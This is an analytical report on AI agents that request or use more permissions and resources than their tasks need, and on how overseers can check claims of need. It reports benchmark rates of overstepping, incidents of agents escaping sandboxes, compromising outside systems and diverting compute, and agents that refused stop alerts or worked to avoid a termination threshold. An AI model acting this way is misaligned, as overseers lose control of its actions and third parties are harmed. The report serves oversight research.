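| *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* | Granting an app an unneeded permission | Yes, in the experts' judgement | 25.6–69.2% by model |
| Zhang and colleagues, AuthorizationBench | Taking an action outside the instructions | Yes | 10.5–26.6% by configuration |
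| Sehwag and colleagues, PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | No | 46.9% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, GrantBox | Carrying out an attacker's instructions | Yes | 84.8% on average |
| Azarm and colleagues, SysAdmin | Seeking power beyond the task | Yes | 0–5.6% by model |

The same model can score very differently across experiments. GPT-5.2 used excess privilege in 9.7% of ToolPrivBench scenarios but sought power in only 1.54% of SysAdmin tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 17.5% on ToolPrivBench, and a version of it granted 69.2% of the unneeded phone permissions. In GrantBox, attacks on it succeeded 74.6% or 94.6% of the time, depending on whether it planned in advance. These gaps are as large as many gaps between models on a single test, so an overall ranking of models by "excess" would mean little.

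Developers have also replaced many of the models with newer ones. PropensityBench covered o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, SysAdmin covered GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and ToolPrivBench covered GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. AuthorizationBench used more recent models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have successors too. None of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Kanchi's results suggest that some newer models overstep less, but the 19.2% rate in AuthorizationBench shows that the problem persisted in models released well after GPT-5.2.

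### Excess outside the benchmarks

Agents have also exceeded their limits in developers' own work. Some used or copied credentials they came across. Anthropic also reported that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox weakness to read files outside the sandbox. The company rated the incident low in severity. Its own monitoring found overreach in fewer than 0.01% of individual model outputs, and it judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

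That rate is much lower than the benchmark rates partly because a task can involve many completions. If each task takes 200 completions, overreach in 0.01% of completions could affect up to 2% of tasks. The rate also includes only the overreach that monitoring detects.

Other incidents had more serious effects. According to Kanchi, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had wrongly treated every system they could reach as part of the test. OpenAI reported the same month that its models had left an isolated test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During training by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, an agent called ROME diverted computing power from its intended use.

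Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model's problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

These cases show that agents can take real access and resources that nobody meant them to use. The reports do not show how often this happens, because they do not count comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

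### Does almost any goal favour acquiring resources?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems will tend to seek money, computing power and continued operation unless their design counteracts this, because these things help with almost any goal. On this view, we should expect a capable agent to request more than its task needs, even if nobody gave it a harmful aim.

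Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that, in a broad class of decision problems, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves its goal, going right is best for three-quarters of its possible goals. An extra permission can also keep more options open by giving the agent more ways to act.

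The proof assumes an agent that always makes the best choice for its goal. It does not show which goals training produces, or that a trained model will pursue them as effectively. The conclusion also depends on the goal. An agent that wants to finish a repair and stay within its user's limits has a reason to decline extra access. If its work ends with the repair, it also has no use for access that would only help next week.

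The experiments fit part of the argument, since agents took more when extra access appeared to help with the task. In ToolPrivBench, GPT-5.2 rarely began with a powerful tool but switched to one after errors. In SysAdmin, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Kanchi's agents interfered more often when the list of actions stated what they would gain.

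There is less evidence that agents collect access for its own sake or to protect themselves. Azarm and colleagues warned some agents that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests. The threat did not increase power-seeking overall, as the judge flagged 1.00% of tasks under this threat alone and 2.00% without it. However, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the warning by going back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it openly wrote that it was trying to stay above the threshold.

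Some agents also refused to stop. Azarm and colleagues sent the agents a security alert partway through their tasks, with the correct code and an instruction to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The researchers recorded the refusals separately from power-seeking. The models' responses expressed doubt that the alerts were genuine, and Claude's mentioned that they had arrived as user messages instead of the expected system messages. A refusal for that reason can be an honest mistake about who has authority, but it still leaves the overseer unable to stop the agent.

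The experiments therefore support the claim that agents tend to take extra access when it looks like a quick way to finish a task. This is narrower than Omohundro's claim, which the experiments test only weakly because the agents had little time to benefit from accumulated power. Even in SysAdmin, where an agent could keep files and tools between tasks, a run ended after ten tasks. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents over days or weeks, which would give early gains in access time to become useful.

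## Why is need harder to check than sufficiency?

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew a way to finish the task without the extra access. An overseer who receives a live request usually does not know of one. The overseer can often confirm that the requested access would be enough, but confirming that less access would not be enough is much harder.

An agent can show that a set of permissions is sufficient by giving one working plan, a sequence of actions that completes the task with those permissions. The overseer can read the plan or try it in a sandbox. Showing that a permission is needed is harder, because the agent has to rule out every plan that does without it, including plans nobody has thought of. Refuting the claim is easier, because one working plan without the permission is enough.

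The same asymmetry appears in automated planning, where programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that a plan is usually short and that a program can check it by carrying out the steps. A proof that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case. A task described by 20 true-or-false facts has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A short argument sometimes covers all of them, but there is no guarantee of finding one.

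### Removing one permission at a time

The most direct test of need is to take a permission away and run the task again. *Aletheia* (2026) describes such a test for coding agents. The agent first does the task with every permission it requested, then repeats it once for each permission, with that one blocked. Each run starts from the original project, so work from one run can't help the next. The agent may change its plan when blocked, so a refused command isn't evidence of need if the finished code still works.

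An overseer can search for a minimal set of permissions by starting with all of them and removing one at a time, running the task after each removal. If the task still works, the overseer leaves that permission out for good, and otherwise puts it back before removing the next. With 20 permissions this takes 20 runs, whereas testing every combination would take about a million.

The shortcut assumes that adding a permission never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This is an instance of the property that *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines as "monotone" for problems of this kind. If this holds, any permission that the test puts back will still be needed at the end, when the agent has even fewer alternatives, so the final set is minimal.

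Software engineers use a faster version called delta debugging to find which parts of an input make a program fail. It tries removing large groups first and moves to smaller ones when that doesn't work. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applied it to a recording of 95 user actions that crashed a web browser and reduced the recording to three actions in 39 runs. The number of runs depends heavily on how the items interact. In the worst case, n items take n² + 3n runs, or 460 for 20 items. For a monotone problem in which every run gives a clear result, the number grows only in proportion to n.

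Grouping related items also helps. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a program for the one that had broken it. Their first search took 470 runs because most combinations of changes did not produce a working program. After they grouped the changes by function, it took only 97. An overseer could similarly group permissions by repository or service.

Agents can violate the monotone assumption. Suppose an agent can publish a file through an old service that requires two permissions or a new one that requires neither. If it loses one permission, it may keep trying the old service until it runs out of steps. If it loses both, the old service disappears from its list of tools, so it uses the new one. Removing the permissions one at a time would make both look necessary. *PRISM* (2026), which predicts which tools an agent needs, therefore checks its predictions against runs with one tool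 missing, with two missing, and with only 20–40% of the tools left.

Even when the assumption holds, the test can miss a smaller set made up of different permissions. Suppose an agent can send out a sales report in two ways. It can read the database, write to a shared folder and send an email, which takes three permissions, or it can call a reporting service, which takes one. If the overseer removes the reporting service first, the task still works, so the overseer leaves it out. The agent then needs all three of the other permissions. The test ends with a minimal set of three, although the reporting service alone would have been enough. Removing the riskiest permissions first makes a bad result less likely, but doesn't guarantee the safest set. And if the agent never requested the reporting service, the overseer can't discover that option by removing permissions.

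Chance failures also cause errors. If an agent fails 20% of the time even with full access, a single run per permission will make about four of 20 unneeded permissions look necessary. Requiring three failures in a row reduces the expected number to 0.16, if the failures are independent, but adds runs. Each run repeats the whole task, so testing a single request this way takes far more work than doing the task once. Removal tests make more sense for a job that an agent will repeat many times, and they need a sandbox where failed attempts do no harm.

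### Actions that every plan must include

An indispensable permission has an exact counterpart in planning research, called a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) gives a broader definition that includes actions every plan must carry out. If "the agent has write access" is a landmark, then write access is indispensable, leaving aside limits on delay and the chance of failure.

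A landmark can also be a set of alternatives. In the earlier example of fetching comments from a private repository, permission to read either issues or pull requests is a landmark, but neither permission is a landmark by itself.

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a task has any plan. This is because a fact is a landmark exactly when no plan remains after ruling out every plan that makes it true. If a task has no plan, every fact counts as a landmark, since there is no plan to serve as a counterexample. An agent could therefore technically prove that it needs any given permission for an impossible task. The overseer should ask for a working plan before considering need.

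Hoffmann and colleagues also give a cheap test that proves some landmarks. It works on a simplified version of the task:

1. Delete every action that would make the fact in question true.
2. Ignore everything that the remaining actions undo or use up, so that a fact stays true once it becomes true.
3. List the facts that are true at the start, add whatever the remaining actions can produce from them, and repeat until nothing new appears.
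4. If the goal is still not on the list, the fact is a landmark.

The test is quick because the list can only grow, and it stops growing once it contains every reachable fact. If the test proves that the goal is unreachable in the simplified task, the goal is also unreachable in the real task, because any plan that works in the real task also works in the simplified one.

An agent may need a resource even when this method fails to prove it, because the agent may be able to reach the goal without that resource only in the simplified task. Suppose an agent has a voucher for one test run on a rented machine and has to run two different tests. It needs a second voucher. But in the simplified task the first voucher is never used up, so the agent can run both tests with it, and the method fails to prove the need. An overseer can accept a request when the method proves need, but shouldn't refuse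 one merely because the method fails to prove it.

The test can also expose a false claim of need. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a traveller wants to get from A to D. The quick route goes through E, and a longer one goes through B and C. The first stage of their method, which looks for likely landmarks along the quickest routes, wrongly lists E. The second stage deletes every move into E, finds that D is still reachable, and drops E. An agent that has found a quick way to do a task can make the same mistake by reporting the access it uses as the only access that would work.

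### Certificates that no plan exists

When the quick test is inconclusive, an agent may still be able to supply a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers of the first international planning competition for unsolvable tasks had no such proofs. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) says that the organisers discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole group of problems if it wrongly reported one as unsolvable.

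Eriksson and colleagues proposed a certificate in the form of a set of states with three properties:

- The starting state is in the set.
- No state that meets the goal is in the set.
- No available action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

If all three conditions hold, the agent starts inside the set and can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, because the states the agent can reach from the start form one.

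For example, suppose an agent says it needs write access to a repository's main branch to publish a repair there. Its certificate could be the set of all states in which the main branch is unchanged. The set includes the starting state and excludes every state in which the repair is published, so the overseer only has to check that no action the agent can take without that access changes the main branch. If the agent can propose a change and ask a colleague to merge it, the certificate fails, and the overseer has found a way to publish the repair without giving the agent write access.

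The set in this example takes one short phrase to describe, but others may need a very long description. Eriksson and colleagues identified several logical formats in which a program can check a certificate in time polynomial in its length, but this can still take too long if the certificate is enormous. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a way to avoid reading the whole proof. A checker questions two programs about a proof that a logical formula has no solution, and compares their answers. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the checker ran several orders of magnitude faster than a program that read the proof, but the programs answering the questions had to do about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver. The method also depends on at least one of the two programs answering without regard to earlier questions, which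 the checker can't verify.

Every such proof is about a description of the task, so it is only as reliable as that description. Wang and Abdulaziz translate planning tasks into another formal language before proving them unsolvable, and considered the translation complicated enough to need its own computer-checked proof. Even a perfect translation can't include an action missing from the original description. Certificates are therefore most promising where a complete list of actions exists, such as a fixed set of tools with documented permissions. There is no such list for an agent that can run any command and browse the web.

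### Proving that a budget is the lowest possible

A request for money similarly implies that no cheaper plan would do the job. For some budgets, a few lines of arithmetic can prove this.

Suppose an agent has to complete at least 100 builds of a program and 60 hours of stress tests. It can rent large machines at $4 an hour and small ones at $3. A large machine completes two builds an hour and a small one completes one, and either can run a stress test at the same time. If a is the number of hours on large machines and b the number on small ones, the agent has to minimise 4a + 3b subject to:

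2a + b ≥ 100 (builds)

a + b ≥ 60 (hours of stress tests)

The agent requests $220 for 40 hours on large machines and 20 on small ones. The overseer can confirm that this is sufficient, since it provides 80 + 20 = 100 builds and 40 + 20 = 60 hours of tests, and costs $160 + $60 = $220.

To prove that nothing cheaper would work, the agent tells the overseer to add the first requirement once and the second twice:

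(2a + b) + 2(a + b) ≥ 100 + 2 × 60

4a + 3b ≥ 220

The left side is now the cost, so every plan that meets both requirements costs at least $220. The overseer doesn't have to compare other combinations of machines or know how the agent found the multipliers. When costs and requirements are linear, as they are here, and the quantities can be fractions, suitable multipliers exist for every problem that has a cheapest plan. Mathematicians call this result linear programming duality.

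*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step, adding multiples of inequalities, to certify that no plan costs less than a given amount. The certificates also allow rounding, which helps when quantities must be whole numbers. For example, if 2x is at least 3 and x is a whole number, x must be at least 2. The paper shows how to make A*, a standard search algorithm, produce such certificates with modest extra work.

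Once the arithmetic is settled, any remaining doubt is about its inputs. If the task needs only 80 builds, 20 hours on large machines and 40 on small ones would suffice, for $200. The agent could therefore add $20 of padding by overstating the number of builds, and its proof would still look perfect. Leaving out an option has a similar effect. If small machines are available elsewhere for $2.50 an hour, the original plan of 40 hours on large machines and 20 on small ones costs $210. The overseer should ask where the figures of 100 and 60 came from and whether the list of machines is complete. These factual questions are usually easier to answer than whether a cheaper combination exists.

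### Asking a challenger to find a cheaper way

Many tasks are too loosely defined for anyone to prove that an agent needs what it requests. An overseer can then ask a second agent to look for a way to do the task with less. The second agent does the laborious search, and the overseer checks only what it finds. If the second agent finds a working plan that uses only read access, the first agent doesn't need write access. Procurement officials use independent cost estimates and competitive bids for much the same purpose.

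If the first agent objects that the challenger's plan would fail, it should name the step that goes wrong, so that the overseer can check that step alone. This exchange resembles a debate in complexity theory, in which a prover defends a statement and a refuter attacks it before a verifier too weak to settle the matter alone. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), the verifier follows a long computation while checking only one part of each of the prover's reports. It chooses that part at random and keeps the choice secret, so the prover can't know which false statements would escape notice.

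Refereed computation applies a similar idea to work that a customer sends to outside computers. *Specular* (2022) describes the basic procedure. The customer gives the same calculation to two servers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the customer compares their intermediate results at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. About 20 rounds narrow a million-step calculation to a single disputed step, which the customer can carry out to see which server is right. The method works if at least one server is honest and the two don't collude. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one protocol of this kind is in commercial use.

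Refereed computation gives a stronger guarantee than a challenger can, because an honest server can always produce the one correct result by doing the calculation. An honest challenger may search hard and still miss a plan that needs fewer resources or permissions. If it finds nothing, the overseer has to consider how likely it was to find such a plan if one existed.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan exists that needs fewer resources or permissions. If the challenger would find such a plan 80% of the time, its failure to find one lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%, so the overseer has learned almost nothing from the search. The overseer can estimate the challenger's success rate by testing it on requests for which such a plan is already known.

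A challenger's failure to find a plan that needs less is weak evidence that none exists if the challenger had less time or information than the first agent, or could not try out its ideas. The same is true if both agents run on the same model and overlook the same alternatives. Incentives also matter. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) presents a mechanism under which two provers who bear the cost of their own computing and care only about their own payoff still report honest results, without the verifier having to check the work. A challenger that receives the same reward whether or not it searches has little reason to search, so an overseer might reward it for each plan it finds that needs less and proves to work.

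### Testing need by sampling

Auditors of automated decisions face a related problem under the EU's data minimisation rule, which limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) proposes a removal test for auditors who can query a model but can't look inside it. The auditor replaces one input, such as a person's occupation, with the same value for everybody and counts how many predictions change. If some replacement value changes almost none of them, the model can probably do without the real data for that input.

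Testing every input with every possible value on every record can take millions of queries. The auditor can instead test a random sample and calculate, with say 95% confidence, a minimum share of predictions that each input affects. Rastegarpanah (2021), in *Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning*, tried this on three models, which classified handwritten digits, predicted incomes and ranked nursery school applications. The best sampling methods concentrated on the inputs that looked least important so far, and matched the guarantee from a full audit with less than 5% of the queries. When Rastegarpanah added an input that the income model never used, these methods detected it with about a tenth of the queries that even sampling required. *PRISM* found a similar advantage in tests on agents' tools, where sampling removals evenly took about ten times as long and was less accurate.

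The audit measures whether an input influences predictions, which is not quite the same as whether the model needs it, because an input can change predictions without making them more accurate. Testing inputs separately can also make necessary information look dispensable. If a model receives both age and year of birth, replacing one may barely change its predictions because the other carries the same information, but replacing both could change them a lot. Rastegarpanah left combinations of inputs to future work.

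An overseer could use the same approach to review an agent's default permissions by withholding one permission from a random sample of tasks and counting how many fail. Each success proves that the task didn't need the permission, while a failure may be due to chance. If 300 tasks in a row succeed, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar tasks need the permission. That is a good reason to remove it from the defaults and let the agent request it for the rare task that needs it.

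## What should an agent's justification contain?

When an agent requests access for one of those rare tasks, the overseer needs a justification to decide whether to grant it. A justification is the statement and evidence an agent gives to show that it needs what it requests. The agent can rarely prove its need outright, but it can break its claim into smaller ones, most of which an overseer can check in minutes.

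### Seven fields and the evidence for each

| Field | What the agent states | Evidence that does not depend on the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| Item and amount | One operation on one resource, or a sum of money or computing time | The service's list of permissions for each operation |
| Step | The step of the task that requires it | The user's instruction; a sandbox run that stops at that step |
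| Narrower alternatives | What the agent tried, and how each attempt failed | The error log or the server's reply |
| Basis of the estimate | The quantities and prices behind the amount | The provider's price list; bills for similar jobs |
| Duration | How long the agent will need the access | Recorded times of earlier runs |
| Effect of refusal | What the agent will do instead, and what that costs | The user's deadline; a trial of the fallback |
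| Return | The event that ends the need, and a latest time | The expiry time set in the credential |

The overseer should collect this evidence directly where possible, because an agent can misquote an error message or invent one. The runtime keeps its own record of every tool call and result, so the agent only has to identify the call and the overseer can look it up.

The narrower alternatives are the most direct evidence of need. But even a genuine error log can be weak evidence, because the agent may have called the narrower tool incorrectly or met a temporary fault like those in ToolPrivBench. The log should include the exact command so the overseer can repeat it. The agent also chooses which alternatives to report, so for common requests an overseer can keep a standard list, such as read-only access or work on a copy, and require the agent to address each one.

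A justification should say what would happen if the request were refused, which helps to separate access the agent needs from access that is merely useful. An agent seeking access has a reason to exaggerate the consequences of refusal, so the overseer should compare its account with the deadline the user set. If a failed attempt would do no damage, the overseer can also refuse the request and see whether the agent finishes the task anyway.

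Authorisation needs separate evidence. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. The overseer therefore has to compare the requested operation with the user's original instruction rather than the agent's summary of it.

### Buying without competition

US federal agencies must normally let suppliers compete for a contract. An official who wants to skip the competition, often because only one supplier seems able to do the job, usually has to write a justification. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lists what the justification must contain at minimum under *6.303-2 Content*, in the version that took effect in March 2026.

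The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has been rewriting it since 2025, and its *FAR Overhaul* moves the list to section 6.104-1. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), nearly all agencies had adopted the rewritten rules as authorised deviations before the council formally proposed a revised version in June 2026.

The older list and the rewritten one each have twelve items. The official must describe what the agency needs, estimate its value, and show why the supplier's unique qualifications or the nature of the purchase require an exception. The official must determine that the cost will be fair and reasonable, and either report market research or explain why nobody did any. Technical staff certify the data behind the request. The rewritten list omits the requirement to explain why the agency has no specification that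 other suppliers could bid on.

Two of the items would improve an agent's justification. The official must list any suppliers that wrote to express interest, so a reviewer can see who might dispute the claim that nobody else can do the job. For an agent, the runtime could attach a list of the other tools available. The official must also state what the agency may do to remove barriers to competition before the next purchase. Similarly, an agent that keeps requesting a broad credential because no narrow tool exists could propose one.

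The rewritten rules do not accept poor planning as a reason to avoid competition. Suppose an agent requests ten machines because it left its tests until the last hour. It may need them by then, but an overseer who always accepts that justification gives agents little incentive to plan ahead.

Larger contracts get more scrutiny. A contracting officer can approve a justification for a contract worth up to $900,000 without anyone else's approval. Above that, an official whose job is to promote competition must approve it, and justifications for contracts over $20 million go to more senior officials. The value includes every option to extend the contract, so an agency can't avoid review by starting with a small contract and extending it. An overseer should likewise count the renewals an AI agent expects to request. The June 2026 proposal would raise the $900,000 limit to $10 million for the Defense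 Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, according to Wiley.

### Showing that other methods would fail

American investigators who want to intercept private communications must make a similar case to a judge. Under section 2518 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they must state whether other methods have failed, or why those methods appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous. Agents also need to be able to explain why they haven't tried an alternative, because they shouldn't have to run a risky command on a live database just to prove that it fails.

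Applicants must also disclose any earlier applications they know of that involved the same people or places, and what the judge decided. An agent's request should likewise list related earlier requests and their outcomes, because otherwise an agent that one overseer refused could ask another.

To extend a wiretap, investigators must report what it has produced or explain why it has produced nothing. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 29 Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits* asks for direct quotations, including one from within seven days of the department's approval. An agent that wants more time or money could similarly provide its latest test results.

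Courts do not interpret the requirement strictly. In *United States v. Kirk Tang Yuk* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a wiretap need not be a last resort. Investigators have to tell the judge how the investigation is going and what makes ordinary methods difficult. But general claims are not enough. In *U.S. v. Barona* (1995), another appeals court explained that the facts must show why ordinary methods would probably fail in the particular case. If they don't, a court can later exclude the wiretap evidence.

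Judges almost never refuse wiretap applications. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table compiled by a privacy organisation, records 13 refusals and 47,795 authorisations from 2000 to 2018, or about one refusal in 3,700 applications. The U.S. Courts' own table, *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, records eight refusals from 2005 to 2015, the same number as EPIC's table for the years both cover.

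These figures don't show that nearly all the wiretaps were necessary, or that the written showing is useless. Judges may approve almost any application in the right form, especially since they hear only from the applicant at this stage and nobody proposes a less intrusive method. But the requirement may also deter investigators from submitting weak applications, which would then never appear in the refusal count. A senior official has to authorise each application before it reaches a judge, and the average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

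Judges can also grant less than the applicant requested, and a narrowed order still counts as authorised. Figures from the separate court that handles foreign intelligence surveillance give some idea of how much a count of refusals can miss. Outside the Beltway's *Charting 33 Years' of FISA Reports to Congress* found that from 2000 to 2012 this court refused 12 of 21,914 applications and modified 498, while the government withdrew 26.

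By law, a wiretap may last no longer than necessary and never more than 30 days without an extension. In 2025, original orders and extensions both averaged 30 days. Applicants and judges apparently treat the maximum as the normal length instead of estimating what each investigation needs. An overseer who limits agents to leases (grants that expire automatically after a set time) should expect many requests for the longest lease available.

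A low refusal rate for agents' requests would be just as ambiguous. The overseer can test the checks, as it can test a challenger, on requests already known to be unnecessary. Letting others challenge a request after it has been approved also helps. Defendants, who have a strong motive to find faults in a wiretap application, can ask a court to suppress the evidence. Agencies must publish most sole-source justifications within 14 days of awarding the contract, so rival suppliers can examine them.

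With both forms, the applicant can act first in an emergency and submit the justification afterwards. An agency that buys this way normally can't sign a contract for longer than a year. Investigators can start certain urgent wiretaps without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats whatever they recorded as illegally obtained. An agent could similarly act under a very short lease and submit the usual evidence afterwards.

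### Justification Proofs

Officials and judges read these documents one at a time, which would be too slow for many agents. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a structured record that software can check before an agent makes a high-stakes change to a computer system. They call it a Justification Proof. It has five parts, which they illustrate with a request to shut down a cloud server:

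- **Change.** The exact action and its target, here the shutdown of one particular server.
- **Context.** The server's traffic, its owner, the systems that depend on it and any protection against deletion.
- **Policy basis.** The rules that apply to the action, with their versions.
- **Risk.** How dangerous the change is and how much approval it requires.
- **Boundary.** The most the system may grant. In the example, this is permission to shut down that server within five minutes, provided that it has no active traffic.

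The agent proposes only the change. Other software collects the context from inventories and monitoring systems, applies the policies and works out the boundary. This separation matters because He and Yu assume the agent may be mistaken or under an attacker's control.

Several separate programs, called evaluators, then examine the same record. Some check the policies, and others check dependencies, assess risk or simulate the result. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk one needs four from at least three kinds. Some changes also go to a person.

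After approval, another program issues a temporary credential and checks that neither the credential nor the agent's actual command goes beyond the boundary. It checks the server's traffic again just before the shutdown.

He and Yu reject free-text explanations as a basis for approval because they can be persuasive but are "often unverifiable". If an agent writes that a server "appears unused", a reviewer has to guess what the agent looked at. With a traffic record, the evaluators and a later auditor can reach their own conclusions without reconstructing the agent's reasoning.

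However, a Justification Proof does not show that a change is needed. None of its five parts covers why the user's task requires the change or what alternatives the agent had. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a website, and the agent proposes to shut down an unrelated idle server. If policy allows the shutdown and nothing depends on the server, the proposal could pass every check. The boundary would limit the credential to the shutdown, but nobody would have checked whether the shutdown was needed. The policy check also doesn't show that the user authorised the shutdown, because an organisation's rules may permit changes that the user never requested.

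He and Yu acknowledge that approval does not mean an action is "globally optimal". They tested the system on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,400 of them unsafe or adversarial. Those 2,400 involved missing or outdated information, protected resources, attempts to exceed the approved boundary, and malformed evaluations. None of these categories covers an action that is safe and permitted but unnecessary, so the test could not measure how well the system detects such actions.

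An overseer could add a sixth part to the justification, listing the narrower alternatives the agent has already tried. The software that collects traffic data could also retrieve the logs of those attempts and repeat the harmless ones. Evaluators could then confirm that those alternatives failed, but not that the agent had tried the right ones.

### Two requests for write access

Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier examples has read access to a repository called "shop", and the user has asked it to fix a failing build. A weak request might consist of these four sentences:

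| Weak request | Can the overseer verify it? |
|---|---|
| "I need write access to your repositories to fix the build properly." | No. The assistant names no particular repository and no step that requires writing. |
| "Read-only access isn't enough for this kind of work." | No. There is no specific operation to test. |
| "I have considered the alternatives and none of them will work." | No. The assistant doesn't identify any alternative. |
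| "I will use the access only where necessary." | No. A log would later show what the assistant changed, but not whether it had to. |

All four sentences might be true, but they would fit almost any request for write access. A stronger request would contain details that could turn out to be wrong:

| Strong request | Can the overseer verify it? |
|---|---|
| "I request write access to the code in 'shop', and no other repository, for 60 minutes." | Yes, by comparing it with the scope and expiry time of the credential. |
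| "You asked me to fix the failing build." | Yes, from the user's message. |
| "The tests pass in my sandbox (run 14) but fail on GitHub's build machines (build 2207)." | Yes, from the two logs. |
| "I installed the build machines' library versions in my sandbox (run 15), and the tests still passed." | Yes, by repeating the run. |
| "The build machines only test code that is already on GitHub, so I have to upload each repair to test it." | Yes, from the build settings. |
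| "The last 20 builds took 8 to 10 minutes each." | Yes, from the build history. |
| "I expect to need up to five attempts, plus ten minutes for editing." | Partly. This is a forecast, but the overseer can compare it with earlier repairs. |
| "If you refuse, I can send you each repair to upload yourself." | Yes, by trying it once. |
| "I can't change the main branch without your approval." | Yes, from the repository's settings. |
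| "I will give up the access as soon as a build passes, or after 60 minutes at the latest." | Partly. The credential can enforce the time limit, but the overseer can check the early return only afterwards. |

The strong request also gives the overseer a reason to refuse it. The user could upload the repairs, so the assistant needs write access only if the user is away and the build can't wait. The sentence about the main branch addresses safety rather than need.

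The assistant may still have missed a better alternative. It could copy the repository on GitHub and test its repairs there, where a mistake couldn't damage the original code. Even if this would work, every verifiable claim in the request could still be true. An overseer who thinks of the copy can tell the assistant to try it first. If the assistant objects that the build needs a password the copy doesn't have, the overseer can check with one test build.

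## How well do people review agents' requests?

A user could check the detailed request for write access to "shop" in a few minutes. But coding agents can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, often showing the user little more than a command. Users approve nearly all of these requests, and experiments suggest that they miss many they should refuse.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described its reviewer model, which approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

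Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

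As with wiretap applications, a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user should refuse 30 of them. A perfect reviewer who refuses those 30 approves 97% of requests, but so does someone who refuses 30 at random and catches only about one of the bad ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that agents were making fewer bad requests. Only a test with a known bad request can distinguish these cases.

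### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

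The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer model's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the testers' drop, but so is a difference between the testers themselves. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

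The testers also had no code or data of their own to lose, so they might have taken more care on a real project. Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer model. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. Anthropic published both results when it announced that the reviewer model would become the default on most of its plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

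The experiment tested whether people notice danger, so the 13.6% figure does not measure how often they would refuse a request that is harmless but unnecessary.

### Requests that go beyond the task

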